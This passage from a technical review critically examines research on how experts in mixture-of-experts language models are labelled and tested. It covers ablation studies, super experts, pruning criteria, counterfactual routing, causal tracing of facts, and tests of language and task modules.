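As a control, Engmann and colleagues ranked the selected experts by their gate weights for the token itself. They accepted one of the 15 cells, the last layer of OLMoE, where the effect was still small ($d$ = 0.231). If the differences followed a normal distribution, removing the higher-weighted expert would do more damage on about 59% of tokens.

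The strongest rejected cell looks almost the same as the accepted one. In layer 23 of the Qwen model, the standard deviation of activations gave a $d$ of 0.222, with a 95% interval of 0.08 to 0.36, compared with 0.09 to 0.37 for the accepted cell. Engmann and colleagues rejected the Qwen cell because its Wilcoxon $p$-value was 0.036, but the accepted cell's was 0.019, which is also above the corrected threshold for the control (0.01). Both cells fail if both tests use corrected thresholds, and both pass if the Wilcoxon test only has to reach 0.05.

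The test could also easily miss a weak relationship. With 200 tokens and a threshold of 0.0025, a true $d$ of 0.2 would pass the t-test only about 40% of the time, and a true $d$ of 0.1 about 5% of the time. Engmann and colleagues argue that the control rules out a lack of statistical power, but it shows only that the test can detect an effect of about 0.23. Averaging their published values over all the layers and models gives a better view of weak effects:

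| Experts ranked by | Average $d$ | Positive cells (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| How often they run | 0.03 | 10 |
| Length of output | 0.06 | 14 |
| Average gate weight | 0.01 | 8 |
| Standard deviation of activations | 0.06 | 12 |
| Gate weight for this token (control) | 0.08 | 13 |

Engmann and colleagues say that the signs are inconsistent across layers, as expected if there were no effect. That is true of average gate weight, but output length is positive in 14 of 15 cells and does nearly as well on average as the control. By chance alone, at least 14 of 15 independent cells would be positive about once in 2,000 tries. But the cells are not fully independent, and picking one statistic out of four after seeing the results exaggerates its significance, so this is only a hint. The fairest reading of the data is that output length very weakly predicts how much damage removing an expert does,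 and average gate weight hardly predicts it at all.

The result also comes from a single corpus, English Wikipedia. An expert that specialises in code or Arabic would rarely matter there, and its statistics would reflect the few tokens it received. Engmann and colleagues also measured only the prediction made at the token where they removed the expert. An expert's output can affect later tokens through attention, so an expert that mattered only to those tokens would have looked unimportant.

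### Redundancy and missed causes

In a second experiment on OLMoE, Engmann and colleagues removed a token's selected experts one after another within a single layer, starting with the highest gate weight. They used 500 tokens per layer. Removing seven of the eight experts raised the average loss by at most 0.083 nats in each of the five earlier layers they tested (0, 1, 7, 8 and 9). A nat is the unit of prediction error when it is measured with natural logarithms, and a rise of 0.083 nats means the probability of the correct token falls by about 8%. In layer 15, the last one, removing two experts raised the loss by 0.155 nats, and removing seven raised it by 0.431 nats, which lowers that probability by about 35%.

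The effect varied widely around these averages. With seven experts removed, the median increase was below 0.02 nats in every layer, including the last. But for the worst 5% of tokens in layer 15, the increase was at least 2.6 nats, which divides the probability of the correct token by about 14 or more. Even in layer 9, the probability of the correct token fell by at least half for the worst 5% of tokens. Those tokens would matter to an auditor interested in rare behaviour.

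Engmann and colleagues call the earlier layers redundant, which suggests that their experts can substitute for one another. Removing the eighth expert as well would help test this. If the loss stayed low with every expert removed, the layer would be contributing little to these predictions, whether or not its experts overlap. Zeroing one expert moved the hidden state about 41 times as far in layer 15 as in layer 0, which is some sign that early layers do contribute little. Low loss after removing seven of eight experts in a single layer also doesn't mean that OLMoE could lose that many in all the earlier layers together.

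Real redundancy creates a different problem, which Mueller illustrates with an example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, both rocks hit it at the same time, and it shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered the bottle, so removing one rock at a time would reveal no cause.

Two experts could mask each other's effects in the same way. Suppose a closing bracket and its only rival would have equal scores without the two experts, and each expert adds 6 to the bracket's lead. With both experts running, the bracket has a probability of 99.9994%. Removing either one leaves it at 99.75%, so each removal looks harmless, but removing both drops it to 50%. Measuring the bracket's lead in score would have identified both experts, because each removal cuts the lead from 12 to 6. Engmann and colleagues measured loss, which hardly changes when only one of the two is removed.

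It isn't clear how often this happens. Mueller points out that causes in a neural network usually add up, so each one has a measurable effect. In 2024 he knew of no demonstration that components of a large language model were redundant in exactly this way. Researchers had found a related pattern, in which one component takes over only when another fails. Every experiment that masks an expert creates this pattern, because the next expert is used instead.

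Mueller recommends switching components on where they are normally off, as well as removing them. For the LaTeX expert, one could force the router to select it after an open bracket in ordinary prose and see whether a closing bracket becomes more likely. An increase would support the claim about the expert's function even if the model could close brackets well without it.

### Experts a model cannot lose

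Jaiswal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Fantastic Experts in MoEs*, removed Mixtral's experts one at a time. They found that removing a few raised perplexity abruptly, while removing others made almost no difference.

In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) traced the largest effects to what they call super experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B has three among its 6,144 experts, in layers 1, 2 and 3. Skipping them whenever the router chose them raised perplexity on WikiText-2 from 8.70 to 59.86, while removing three random experts raised it only to 8.71. Skipping the super experts also lowered the model's score on a set of 500 mathematics problems from 88% to 1.4% when it reasoned at length before answering, and it repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

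Su and colleagues also found that the router sends the first token of a text to these experts with very high scores, whatever the text is about. The experts add a few extremely large values to that token's hidden state. In later layers, other tokens then attend heavily to the first token. This pattern, known as an attention sink, keeps the distribution of attention stable. Removing the three experts reduced attention to the first token by roughly 90%.

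Su and colleagues found these same experts with web text, Chinese exam questions, mathematics and code, so no topic label would fit them. A search for an Arabic or a legal expert would therefore overlook the experts whose removal harms Qwen3-30B-A3B most.

Engmann and colleagues would probably have missed super experts. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two, in layers 3 and 4, but the study tested only layers 1, 7, 13, 20 and 26. Its measure would also have overlooked most of the damage from removing a super expert, because that damage appears at later tokens. Su and colleagues located super experts by the largest value in an expert's output, then removed them to confirm that the model needed them. So some statistics from ordinary runs can predict the results of an intervention, at least in extreme cases.

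Removing an expert with a more recognisable subject can also change a model's predictions. Ternovtsii and Bilak zeroed the weights of single experts in their small cosine-routed models. For the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", removing one expert in layer 6 lowered the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%. This is the largest single-expert effect they report, and they designed the model for this kind of control, so it does not show how large the effect typically is.

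*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) applied a similar test to larger models, using facts that a model gets right in some languages and wrong in others. Removing the experts located for a question did much more damage than removing random ones. Removing experts located for a different question did only slightly more damage than removing random ones, so the method was not just picking experts that every answer needs. Yet in GLM-4.5-Air, only 69 of 381 facts (18%) became unavailable in every language. For the rest, the model could still produce the answer in at least one language without the experts that supposedly held it.

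### Pruning by routing statistics

Engmann and colleagues argue that pruning works because many experts are redundant. In their view, most experts in the earlier layers can be removed without harm, so any criterion for choosing which ones to remove will look successful. Lasby and colleagues removed up to half the experts from much larger models, and their results are a good test of this explanation.

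They compared three criteria. The first removes the experts that run least often, and the second those with the smallest output length added up over all tokens. The third, REAP, is their own method. It removes the experts with the lowest

$$S_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} g_j(x)\,\lVert E_j(x)\rVert_2$$

where $X_j$ is the set of tokens on which expert $j$ runs. This is the average length of what the expert adds to the residual stream when it runs, so a rarely used expert can still score highly. The table gives average scores on coding tests with half the experts gone and no retraining.

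| Model | Intact | By frequency | By total output length | REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.558 | 0.452 | 0.530 | 0.541 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.580 | 0.308 | 0.487 | 0.515 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 0.636 | 0.010 | 0.580 | 0.619 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.631 | 0.056 | 0.487 | 0.624 |

The choice of pruning criterion matters when half the experts are removed. Removing the least-used half of the experts in Qwen3-Coder-480B destroyed its ability to code, while removing the same number with REAP hardly affected it. At 25%, the three criteria gave almost equal scores in Qwen3-30B-A3B (0.551 to 0.554), but pruning by frequency had already cut Kimi-K2's score to 0.284.

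This doesn't contradict what Engmann and colleagues measured. They removed one expert from one token, and they accept that their result does not directly refute pruning as engineers practise it. A difference too small to detect in that test can add up over thousands of experts and every token of an answer. Heavy pruning also reduces redundancy, because it may remove the expert that would have compensated for a missing one. Engmann and colleagues' explanation of why pruning works still seems too broad. The criteria also rank in the same order in the larger models as in the averages above, where output length did somewhat better than frequency.

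Lasby and colleagues also found that the choice of which experts to prune depends on the text used to rank them. When they ranked experts on general web text instead of programming data, coding accuracy collapsed, and some of the pruned models scored zero. This is evidence that a model's dependence on particular experts varies with subject matter, and that experts that seem dispensable on web text can be needed for code. But because half the experts were removed at once, we can't tell which ones were responsible. Pruning can also affect abilities other than coding. Qwen3-30B-A3B lost little of its coding ability under REAP at 50%, but its average on multiple-choice questions fell from 0.721 to 0.503.

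### Better routes that the router did not take

Removing experts shows what a model loses without them, but not whether other experts would have done better, so Yoon and colleagues swapped whole sets of experts. They used correct solutions that Qwen3-30B-A3B had written for hard mathematics problems. For each token, they compared the eight experts the router chose in the last layer with 32 alternative sets of eight. They drew the alternatives from the 32 experts with the highest router scores, adding random noise to the scores to vary the selection. Every set required the same amount of computation, and they scored each one by the probability the model gave to the solution's next token when using it.

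Yoon and colleagues sorted tokens into three groups by their average probability under the alternatives: confident (above 90%), ambiguous (between 50% and 90%), and fragile (50% or less).

| | Confident | Ambiguous | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Router's route is the best of the 33 | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Router's route is in the top ten | 80.5% | 26.5% | 36.7% |
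| Probability with the router's route | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Probability with the best route | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |

On fragile tokens, the best alternative raised the probability of the next token by 20 percentage points. The gap was 11 to 13 points in the first and middle layers, and 12 to 25 points in the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and OLMoE-1B-7B.

Choosing the best of 33 routes after seeing the answer makes the alternatives look better than they are, since the best of many varied attempts will usually beat any single one. The next token may also have been chosen by luck, in which case a good route would not be expected to favour it, as Yoon and colleagues acknowledge. Compared more fairly, with the average alternative, the router's route did about equally well at every level of difficulty. It reached the top ten on fragile tokens 37% of the time, compared with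 30% for a random route.

Among the 32 experts it scored highest, the router's ranking is a poor guide to which would best predict a hard token. Every alternative came from those 32, so the result does not mean that the router chooses at random from all 128.

A likely reason is that training gives the router no direct feedback on experts it did not select. If $C$ is the prediction loss and $y$ the layer's output, the training signal for the router's score of expert $j$ is

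$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_j} = \begin{cases} g_j\,\nabla_y C \cdot \big(E_j(x) - y\big) & \text{if expert } j \text{ ran} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A selected expert's score goes up if shifting the mixture towards its output would lower the loss.

To test whether routing could be improved, Yoon and colleagues retrained only the last layer's router, less than 0.001% of the model's parameters, to prefer routes that had lowered the loss on hard tokens. For both Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b, this slightly raised the chance that at least one of several attempts at a competition problem was correct. They present the gain as proof that some errors come from routing, not as a practical method. The effect on individual tokens was mixed. On the same solutions, the share of fragile tokens for which the router's route was best rose from 0.6% to 1.9%, but the average probability in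 that group fell from 37.5% to 35.0%. The two averages cover slightly different tokens because some tokens moved between groups.

These results undermine a common reading of expert labels, that a token goes to the Arabic expert because that expert is best suited to it. On easy tokens, almost any of the experts the router scores highly would do, so being selected is no sign of special competence. On hard tokens, better sets of experts were often available, but the router did not choose them. The selection claim itself still holds, because a router can respond reliably to Arabic and still pick a poor set of experts for it.

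### Tracing a fact to one expert

Patching can test whether a particular expert carries useful information. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) used it on short factual prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in". They measured how much higher the model scored the true answer (Virginia) than a false one (Milan). Then they added random noise to the subject of the sentence, which reduced this lead. Finally, they restored parts of the original computation and measured how much of the lead came back, which they called the rescue.

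They first restored the output of an entire mixture-of-experts layer at the last token of the prompt. In the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, layer 44 gave the largest rescue on the 128 prompts used for the search. Its rescue averaged 0.901 on 128 new prompts.

A layer's output is a sum over eight experts, so this doesn't reveal which of them mattered. Lu and colleagues therefore restored one expert at a time by adding

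$$\delta_e = c_e(x_{\text{clean}}) - c_e(x_{\text{noised}})$$

to the layer's output in the noisy run. Here $c_e$ is the expert's output multiplied by its gate weight, or zero if the router did not select it. They left the route and the other gate weights alone, so no other expert stepped in.

Expert 69 gave an average rescue of 0.463, or 51.4% of the whole layer's rescue. Other experts that had run on the same prompts averaged about 0.06. Expert 69's advantage could have come from a higher gate weight or a larger patch. When Lu and colleagues compared it with the expert closest to it in gate weight and scaled both patches to the same length, its lead shrank from 0.459 to 0.188. Patches taken from a different fact gave a rescue of −0.032, so the expert's output carried information about the particular fact.

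This is much better evidence than a count or a matching description, but it supports a modest claim. Expert 69 was the most helpful active expert in 53 of the 115 prompts where a ranking was possible. Restoring it never made the true answer the model's first choice, and restoring the rest of the layer as well added another 0.458. A rescue also doesn't show that the model depends on expert 69, because an intact model might recall the same facts without it.

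The breakdown by type of fact also suggests that the expert helps with places rather than with recalling facts in general, and that "factual recall expert" would be the wrong label. The rescue was 1.07 for the country something is in and 1.39 for a person's place of work, but only 0.02 for genre and 0.04 for the position an athlete plays. These figures are rough because most of these groups had only five to seven prompts.

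In Mixtral, the same method gave a different result. Restoring all of layer 19 gave a rescue of 0.457, but the expert that had looked best in the search contributed only 0.099, less than the other expert running alongside it. Lu and colleagues then restored pairs of experts. The rescue from the two experts the router had chosen on the clean prompt was 0.303 higher than from random pairs, but this is an easy comparison because experts that did not run in either version of the prompt have nothing to restore. When they compared the router's pair only with pairs of experts that had run in at least one version, its rescue was still 0.176 higher. For these facts, the useful information was therefore in the pair rather than in the single expert the search had picked.

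## Testing whether a group of experts is a separate module

A label may fit a group of experts even when it fits none of them individually. In Mixtral, the useful information about a fact was in a pair of experts, and a language or a subject such as mathematics could plausibly occupy dozens. Researchers often call such a group a module, which implies that the group does only one job and that the model can do its other jobs without it.

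### Damage to one ability and to the others

Suppose someone removes 16 experts that are busy on Arabic text, and the model's loss on Arabic rises by 1.0 nats. Removing any 16 experts might do some damage, though, and these might matter just as much for English. To support an exclusivity claim, the experimenter has to measure the damage to Arabic and the damage to everything else, and compare both with the damage from random groups of the same size. Some invented results show what can go wrong without these comparisons:

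| Experts removed | Rise in loss on Arabic | Rise in loss on English |
|---|---|---|
| Average random group | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Group 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Group 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Group 3 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Group 1 matters to both languages, which testing only on Arabic would not reveal. Removing group 2 hurts Arabic four times as much as English, but removing a random group would hurt Arabic just as much. Group 3 is the only plausible Arabic module. Removing it raises the loss on English by 0.4 nats, but removing a random group raises it by the same amount on average.

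The quantity to look at is therefore the excess over random groups,

$$\text{excess}(F, A) = \Delta(F, A) - \overline{\Delta}(R, A)$$

where $\Delta(F, A)$ is the rise in loss on ability $A$ after removing group $F$, and $\overline{\Delta}(R, A)$ is the average rise after removing random groups. An Arabic module should have a large excess on Arabic and an excess close to zero on everything else.

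Even random groups of the same size can be an unfair comparison, because researchers usually pick a group because it handles a lot of Arabic. Suppose 16 of the 128 experts in a layer receive an eighth of all routing and have a lift of 4 for Arabic. They would receive half of the Arabic routing, so masking them reroutes four times as much Arabic text as masking a typical random group. Some of the extra damage could come simply from rerouting more text. Random groups that handle the same share of Arabic text would be a stricter control.

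It also matters whether researchers choose the group before or after seeing the effects of removing it. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, the researchers tried several cutoffs for excluding generally active experts. They chose one after seeing how each cutoff changed the effects of removing the experts located for the question being tested and of removing those located for a different question. They report this openly, but choosing a group partly by the effect of removing it can make the group look more special than it is.

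### Six groups in Command A+

Salomone and colleagues avoided that problem by choosing six groups, and the supposed job of each, before they removed anything. The jobs were Arabic, Spanish, Chinese, mathematics, code and general reasoning. Each group consisted of the 16 experts, out of the 128 in a Command A+ layer, with the highest lift for that kind of text. They masked one group at a time and measured how much the loss rose on every job.

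A group counts as a module if it meets two conditions. First, the damage to its own job must exceed the mean plus two standard deviations of the damage from about ten random groups of 16 experts. Second, the damage to every other job must be no more than a third of the damage to its own.

The lenient version of the rule, which they registered in advance, uses the best estimates. The strict version uses 95% intervals from bootstrapping, which means recalculating each result many times on test items redrawn at random from the original set. It requires

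$$\Delta_{\text{own}}^{\text{low}} > \mu + 2\sigma \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta_{\text{other}}^{\text{high}} < \tfrac{1}{3}\,\Delta_{\text{own}}^{\text{low}}$$

where "low" and "high" are the ends of the intervals, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation for the random groups. The language results below come from Wikipedia articles, and all figures are in nats.

| Group | Damage to own job (95% interval) | Random band | Worst damage to another job | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
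|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 (1.73–1.86) | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | Pass | Pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 (1.23–1.36) | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | Pass | Fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 (0.59–0.67) | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | Fail | Fail |
| Mathematics | 0.37 (0.33–0.41) | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | Pass | Fail |
| Code | 0.49 (0.39–0.61) | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | Fail | Fail |
| General | 0.10 (0.05–0.16) | 0.19 | not given | Fail | Fail |

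Removing the Arabic group raised perplexity on Arabic from 8.2 to 49. This damage of 1.80 nats is nearly three times the random band. The damage on English was 0.43 nats, below the limit of 0.60 (a third of the Arabic damage), so the group passes. It still passes under the strict rule, which lowers the limit to 0.58, a third of 1.73.

For the Spanish group, the lenient limit is a third of 1.29, or 0.43. The damage to Arabic is also 0.43 to two decimal places, and the group passes by 0.002. It fails the strict rule, which sets the limit at a third of 1.23, or 0.41, because even the best estimate of the damage to Arabic is higher than that.

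The mathematics group has a wider margin under the lenient rule, with damage of 0.08 to general reasoning against a limit of 0.12. It fails the strict rule because the interval around 0.08 reaches or exceeds the limit of 0.11, so more test questions might have changed the verdict.

The number of modules also depends on setting the limit at one third. Under the lenient rule, a limit of one quarter would have admitted Arabic and mathematics, and a limit of 40% would have admitted those two plus Spanish and code. Salomone and colleagues acknowledge that the lenient count depends on the limit, and their headline count of one module comes from the strict rule.

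### Whether removing Spanish experts specifically hurts Arabic

Removing the Spanish group damaged Arabic by 0.43 nats, which Salomone and colleagues describe as the Spanish group bleeding into Arabic. But removing 16 random experts could easily have done as much damage, since the band for random groups on Arabic goes up to 0.64 nats. Although the Spanish and Arabic groups share two experts, the damage is not clear evidence that the two languages depend on each other's experts.

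The rule allows this because it compares the damage to a group's own job with the damage from removing random groups, but uses only the raw number for damage to other jobs. The same check is possible for two more groups. Removing the mathematics group lowered general reasoning by 0.08, well inside the band of 0.19. Removing the code group lowered mathematics by 0.17, slightly above the band of 0.15. Code is the only one of the three groups whose removal damaged another job more than random removal might.

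Subtracting the average damage from random groups could change whether the Spanish group counts as a separate module. The paper gives only the top of each band, so we have to guess the average. If random groups caused an average of 0.4 nats of damage in both languages, the Spanish group's excess damage would be 0.89 nats on Spanish and 0.03 on Arabic. The ratio of Arabic to Spanish damage would then fall from 33% to 3%. If the average were only 0.1 nats, the ratio would be 28%. The Spanish group might therefore be a fairly clean module that did worse under the rule because of general damage.

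The Spanish result also varied with the test text and the model's numerical precision. The Spanish group had looked selective on FLORES-200, a collection of translated passages, but was borderline on the Wikipedia articles. Salomone and colleagues had used a version of the model with weights compressed to four bits. When they repeated the test at full precision, the Spanish group failed by 0.015 instead of passing by 0.002, while the Arabic group passed again, with damage of 1.81.

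### What the groups contained

Salomone and colleagues also seem to have defined their groups by expert number, regardless of layer. They identify the two experts shared by the Spanish and Arabic groups only as 30 and 86, and they masked each group at every mixture-of-experts layer. With 32 layers, a group of 16 numbers would cover about 512 experts, an eighth of the total. The damage from masking random groups fits this reading. Removing three random experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B hardly changed perplexity, so it would be surprising if removing only 16 of about 4,000 raised Command A+'s loss by half a nat.

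Experts are numbered separately in each layer, so a real Spanish module would have differently numbered experts in each layer. Removing the same 16 numbers throughout the model would remove some of the module's experts, miss others and remove many unrelated ones, which would increase the general damage. The failure of five groups is therefore weak evidence that Command A+ lacks modules for those jobs. Choosing the top experts separately in each layer would be a better test.

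The Arabic result is harder to dismiss, since the group passed despite this handicap. But the table compares languages only with other languages, and mathematics, code and general reasoning only with one another, so any damage to mathematics from removing the Arabic group did not count. The study also did not include Persian or Urdu, which use versions of the Arabic script. Salomone and colleagues suggest that Arabic separates so well because its script and vocabulary are distinctive. If that is right, the group might be a module for the script, in which case removing it would also harm the model's performance in Persian.

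### Metrics and controls

The verdicts also depended on how the researchers measured damage. The mathematics group looked selective when they scored mathematics by the likelihood of the correct solution. But when they counted the problems solved, removing the group lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on mathematics and 11 on a general exam, a ratio far above the one-third limit. They think mathematics and the exam need the same reasoning machinery, which shows only when the model has to work out an answer.

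That is plausible, but the accuracy tests used 25 mathematics problems and 80 exam questions, so the drops amount to four problems and about nine questions. For code, the pattern was reversed. Removing the group raised the loss on the text of coding problems by 1.29 nats but did not change accuracy on 60 programming tasks. A model can get worse at predicting how someone words a programming task without getting worse at solving it, so anyone who calls a group "the code experts" should specify which ability they mean. With only 60 tasks, the test could also have missed a small effect on solving them.

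Ten random groups is a small sample for estimating a band. If the damage from random groups follows a normal distribution, 4% to 5% of new random groups would exceed a band estimated from ten draws. This hardly matters for Arabic, but it makes a result just above the band less convincing.

As a positive control, Salomone and colleagues applied their pipeline to Qwen3-30B-A3B, where earlier work had reported separate experts for languages and tasks. The lists of top experts for two languages overlapped by 0.60 on average (as a share of all the experts on either list), while the lists for a language and a task overlapped by only 0.19. For Command A+, the overlap was 0.49 between two languages and 0.40 between a language and a capability, rather than a task.

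The control shows that the method can find separation in routing, but not that the removal test would identify a real module, because the reported comparison involves no removal. The researchers acknowledge that the study also has no negative control. One such control would be to split Arabic articles randomly into two halves, form a group of experts for one half, and check that the test does not identify that group as a module.

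### Language experts in another model

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, also measured both kinds of damage, this time in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They called an expert exclusive to a language if that language accounted for more than a set share of the expert's routing frequency, added up over all the languages. They then masked each language's exclusive experts in the early, middle or late layers and tested the model on mathematics problems in eight languages. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, from masking early layers:

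| Language whose experts they masked | Same language | Average of the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | −48.0 | −1.6 |
| Bengali | −31.2 | −2.7 |
| Chinese | −5.6 | −1.3 |
| English | −0.8 | −1.5 |
| Spanish | −0.4 | −0.8 |

(The caption to the published table defines the last column the other way round, but the accuracies only add up under this definition.)

The damage to Swahili and Bengali is large and very selective. The table has no random groups of experts for comparison, but a random group would be unlikely to lower Swahili by 48 points and the other languages by less than two on average. That average could still hide serious damage to one of the other languages.

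The English result shows that a model can route a language to exclusive experts without depending on them much. English and Chinese had the most exclusive experts, but masking the English ones in early layers lowered English performance by only 0.8 points. The Spanish result is harder to interpret because its language group had very few exclusive experts, so masking them removed little. The comparison between layers has the same problem. Masking the middle layers' exclusive experts lowered Swahili performance by only 6.8 points, and Chen and colleagues take such results as evidence that languages share those layers. But those layers also had the fewest exclusive experts to mask.

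### Steering the router towards a group

Researchers can also test a group by making the model use it more. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, began by counting which experts four models used on translated passages. Routing for other languages generally differed most from English in the early and late layers and least in the middle. In the middle layers, routing was more like English for languages in which a model performed well. They suspected that the model did worse in some languages because it did not use the experts it used for the same task in English.

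An expert counted as a mathematics expert if the fraction of tokens on which it ran was higher in English mathematics problems than in general English text by more than a set threshold. Medical experts were selected in the same way, and "multilingual" experts were selected by comparing other languages with English.

With a threshold of 0.3 or more, no expert in any of the four models was both multilingual and a mathematics or medical expert. Bandarkar and colleagues regard this as convincing evidence of modularity. The result for gpt-oss-20b isn't convincing on its own, because 9 of its 768 experts qualified for mathematics and 63 as multilingual, and two independent sets of those sizes would have no expert in common about 46% of the time. The lack of overlap in all four models is more informative, but how much more depends on the sizes of the sets in the other three. These results also concern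 only routing, so they don't show whether one set can work without the other.

They then changed the router's scores while the model answered questions in other languages. The gentler method raises the score $z_k$ of each chosen expert by a fraction of the spread of all the scores:

$$z'_k = z_k + \lambda\, s(z)$$

Here $s(z)$ is the standard deviation of the scores, and $\lambda$ was 0.5. In the earlier example with scores of 2.0, 1.5, 0.5 and 0, this would raise C from 0.5 to about 0.9, still below B's 1.5. The gentler method therefore adds an expert only when it was already close to being selected. If the router would have selected the expert anyway, the method increases its gate weight. The harsher method sets the expert's score to the highest in the layer, which nearly always makes the router select it.

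Average accuracy over the non-English languages rose in every case:

| Model | Mathematics | Experts promoted | Medicine | Experts promoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.4% to 78.0% | 22 | 68.2% to 69.1% | 23 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 57.5% to 58.9% | 12 | 57.8% to 58.8% | 2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 68.9% to 71.5% | 9 | 63.8% to 64.5% | 6 |

Results for individual languages varied much more. In gpt-oss-20b, mathematics scores rose by 9.6 points in Swahili and fell by 2.8 in Chinese. Each mathematics test had only 250 questions, so some of this variation is noise. Bandarkar and colleagues nevertheless report that the gains are statistically significant across languages. They chose the threshold and the strength of the intervention separately for each model. If they used the test questions to make those choices, the gains are somewhat inflated.

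The gains are evidence that the promoted experts can help with mathematics in other languages, but much weaker evidence that the gap with English exists mainly because the models fail to use these experts. Before steering, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 95.2% on the English mathematics problems, 18.8 points above its average in other languages. Steering closed about a twelfth of that gap, and about an eighth of the gap in gpt-oss-20b.

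The gains also don't show that the experts form a separate module, because promoting a group reveals only something it can do. Bandarkar and colleagues also tried switching experts off, which always made the models worse. They could suppress many multilingual experts in the middle layers, or task experts in the early and late layers, without much harm. Performance dropped sharply when they suppressed multilingual experts in the early and late layers, or task experts in the middle layers. This fits their view that languages and tasks use different parts of the model, but they describe these trials only briefly and don't report the scores needed to test selectivity.

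### What a successful edit proves

Bandarkar and colleagues found that random or slightly misplaced interventions made the models worse, which suggests that the choice of experts and layers mattered. Research on ordinary language models, which have no experts, gives reasons to be careful about also concluding that the method worked because it acted where the model does its mathematics.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues studied 652 facts that GPT-J could output correctly. To locate each fact, they used causal tracing, the noise-and-restore test that Lu and colleagues later applied to experts. Then they edited one layer's weights to make the model output a false claim, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden.

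Edits did not work better in the layers where tracing seemed to locate the fact. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

Part of the reason could be that the edits nearly always succeeded, with average scores of at least 96% in every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation to predict. But they also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In those tests the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information stored in another. If so, tracing may still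 locate the information correctly, but a successful edit doesn't confirm that it does.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this with random locations. Earlier work had made a model more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, the parallel units that carry out the attention step. Wang and Veitch found that random heads often did just as well as the chosen ones when they used training to find the best edit for each set. They also edited 24 random heads one at a time, and for five of them the edit worked as well as retraining the whole model. The simple edit from the earlier work was much less effective on random heads, which made the chosen heads look special.

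This weakens the argument from Bandarkar and colleagues' failed interventions. Random experts may have failed because the settings did not suit them. A fairer comparison would tune the layers, strength and selection for random groups as carefully as for the mathematics experts. But Wang and Veitch could add any vector to a head's output, whereas someone steering a router can only change the mix of outputs from the model's existing experts. Random experts may therefore be less able to produce a wanted result, which would make success with a particular group more informative.

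### Whether the effect follows what routing encodes

A steering effect supports a label better if it depends on what the label describes. *RouteVerify* (Du, Rossi and Hu, 2026) tested this in nine mixture-of-experts models that judged whether a step in a mathematical solution was correct. The test used 290 pairs of solutions. Both solutions in a pair addressed the same problem, but one was correct and the other made its first error at the step being judged.

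Du and colleagues trained a simple classifier for each of eight models to tell correct steps from wrong ones using only the router's scores. Given one step of each kind, the classifier ranked them correctly 80% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. They then recorded the router's scores on one solution and substituted them while the model read another, leaving the text unchanged. Doing this in all layers and throughout the step shifted the model's judgement in all nine models, and by more than random changes of the same size did.

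The shift could have a simpler cause than the judgement following the correctness encoded in the routing: swapping the routing may just confuse the model. Suppose the model's margin, meaning its preference for "incorrect", is −1 on a correct step and +1 on a wrong one. If the swap only confuses the model, both margins move to 0. The correct step then looks worse and the wrong step looks better, as if each had taken on the other's verdict, even though the substituted scores contained no information about correctness.

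To rule this out, Du and colleagues kept the text fixed and substituted routing from either a correct step in another problem or a wrong step in that same problem. If the judgement follows correctness, the wrong step's routing should produce a higher margin. When routing was substituted in all layers, the difference was clearly positive in only one model, gpt-oss-20b, at 0.070 (95% interval 0.018 to 0.123). With nine independent models and no true effect, at least one such interval would lie above zero about one time in five, so this result could be due to chance.

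The test could detect such a difference. When the residual stream itself was replaced in a single layer, the wrong step's version produced a higher margin in eight of the nine models. A stronger result was likely there, because the residual stream carries far more information than the router's scores do. The negative result for routing is more certain in some models than in others. In Gemma 4, the interval ran from −0.01 to 0.45, so a substantial effect is still possible.

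*RouteVerify* replaced the scores of all experts at once, so it doesn't test any one group, but its design would suit the mathematics experts. Someone could take the same mathematics questions in Swahili and promote either the mathematics experts or an equal number of medical experts from the same layers, tuning both interventions with equal care. If the medical experts helped as much, the gain would not depend on the group's speciality. In their published results, Bandarkar and colleagues tested each group only on its own subject.

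## Models whose experts have assigned or known roles

Salomone and colleagues could not confirm that their removal test would detect a real module, because nobody knows which modules Command A+ contains. Every test so far has had this problem. Researchers can check whether a label predicts routing or whether removing an expert does damage, but they have no known correct explanation to compare against. Some have therefore built models in which they assigned the experts' roles in advance, or trained models on text for which they know how the router should divide the tokens. They can then check whether an explanation is correct.

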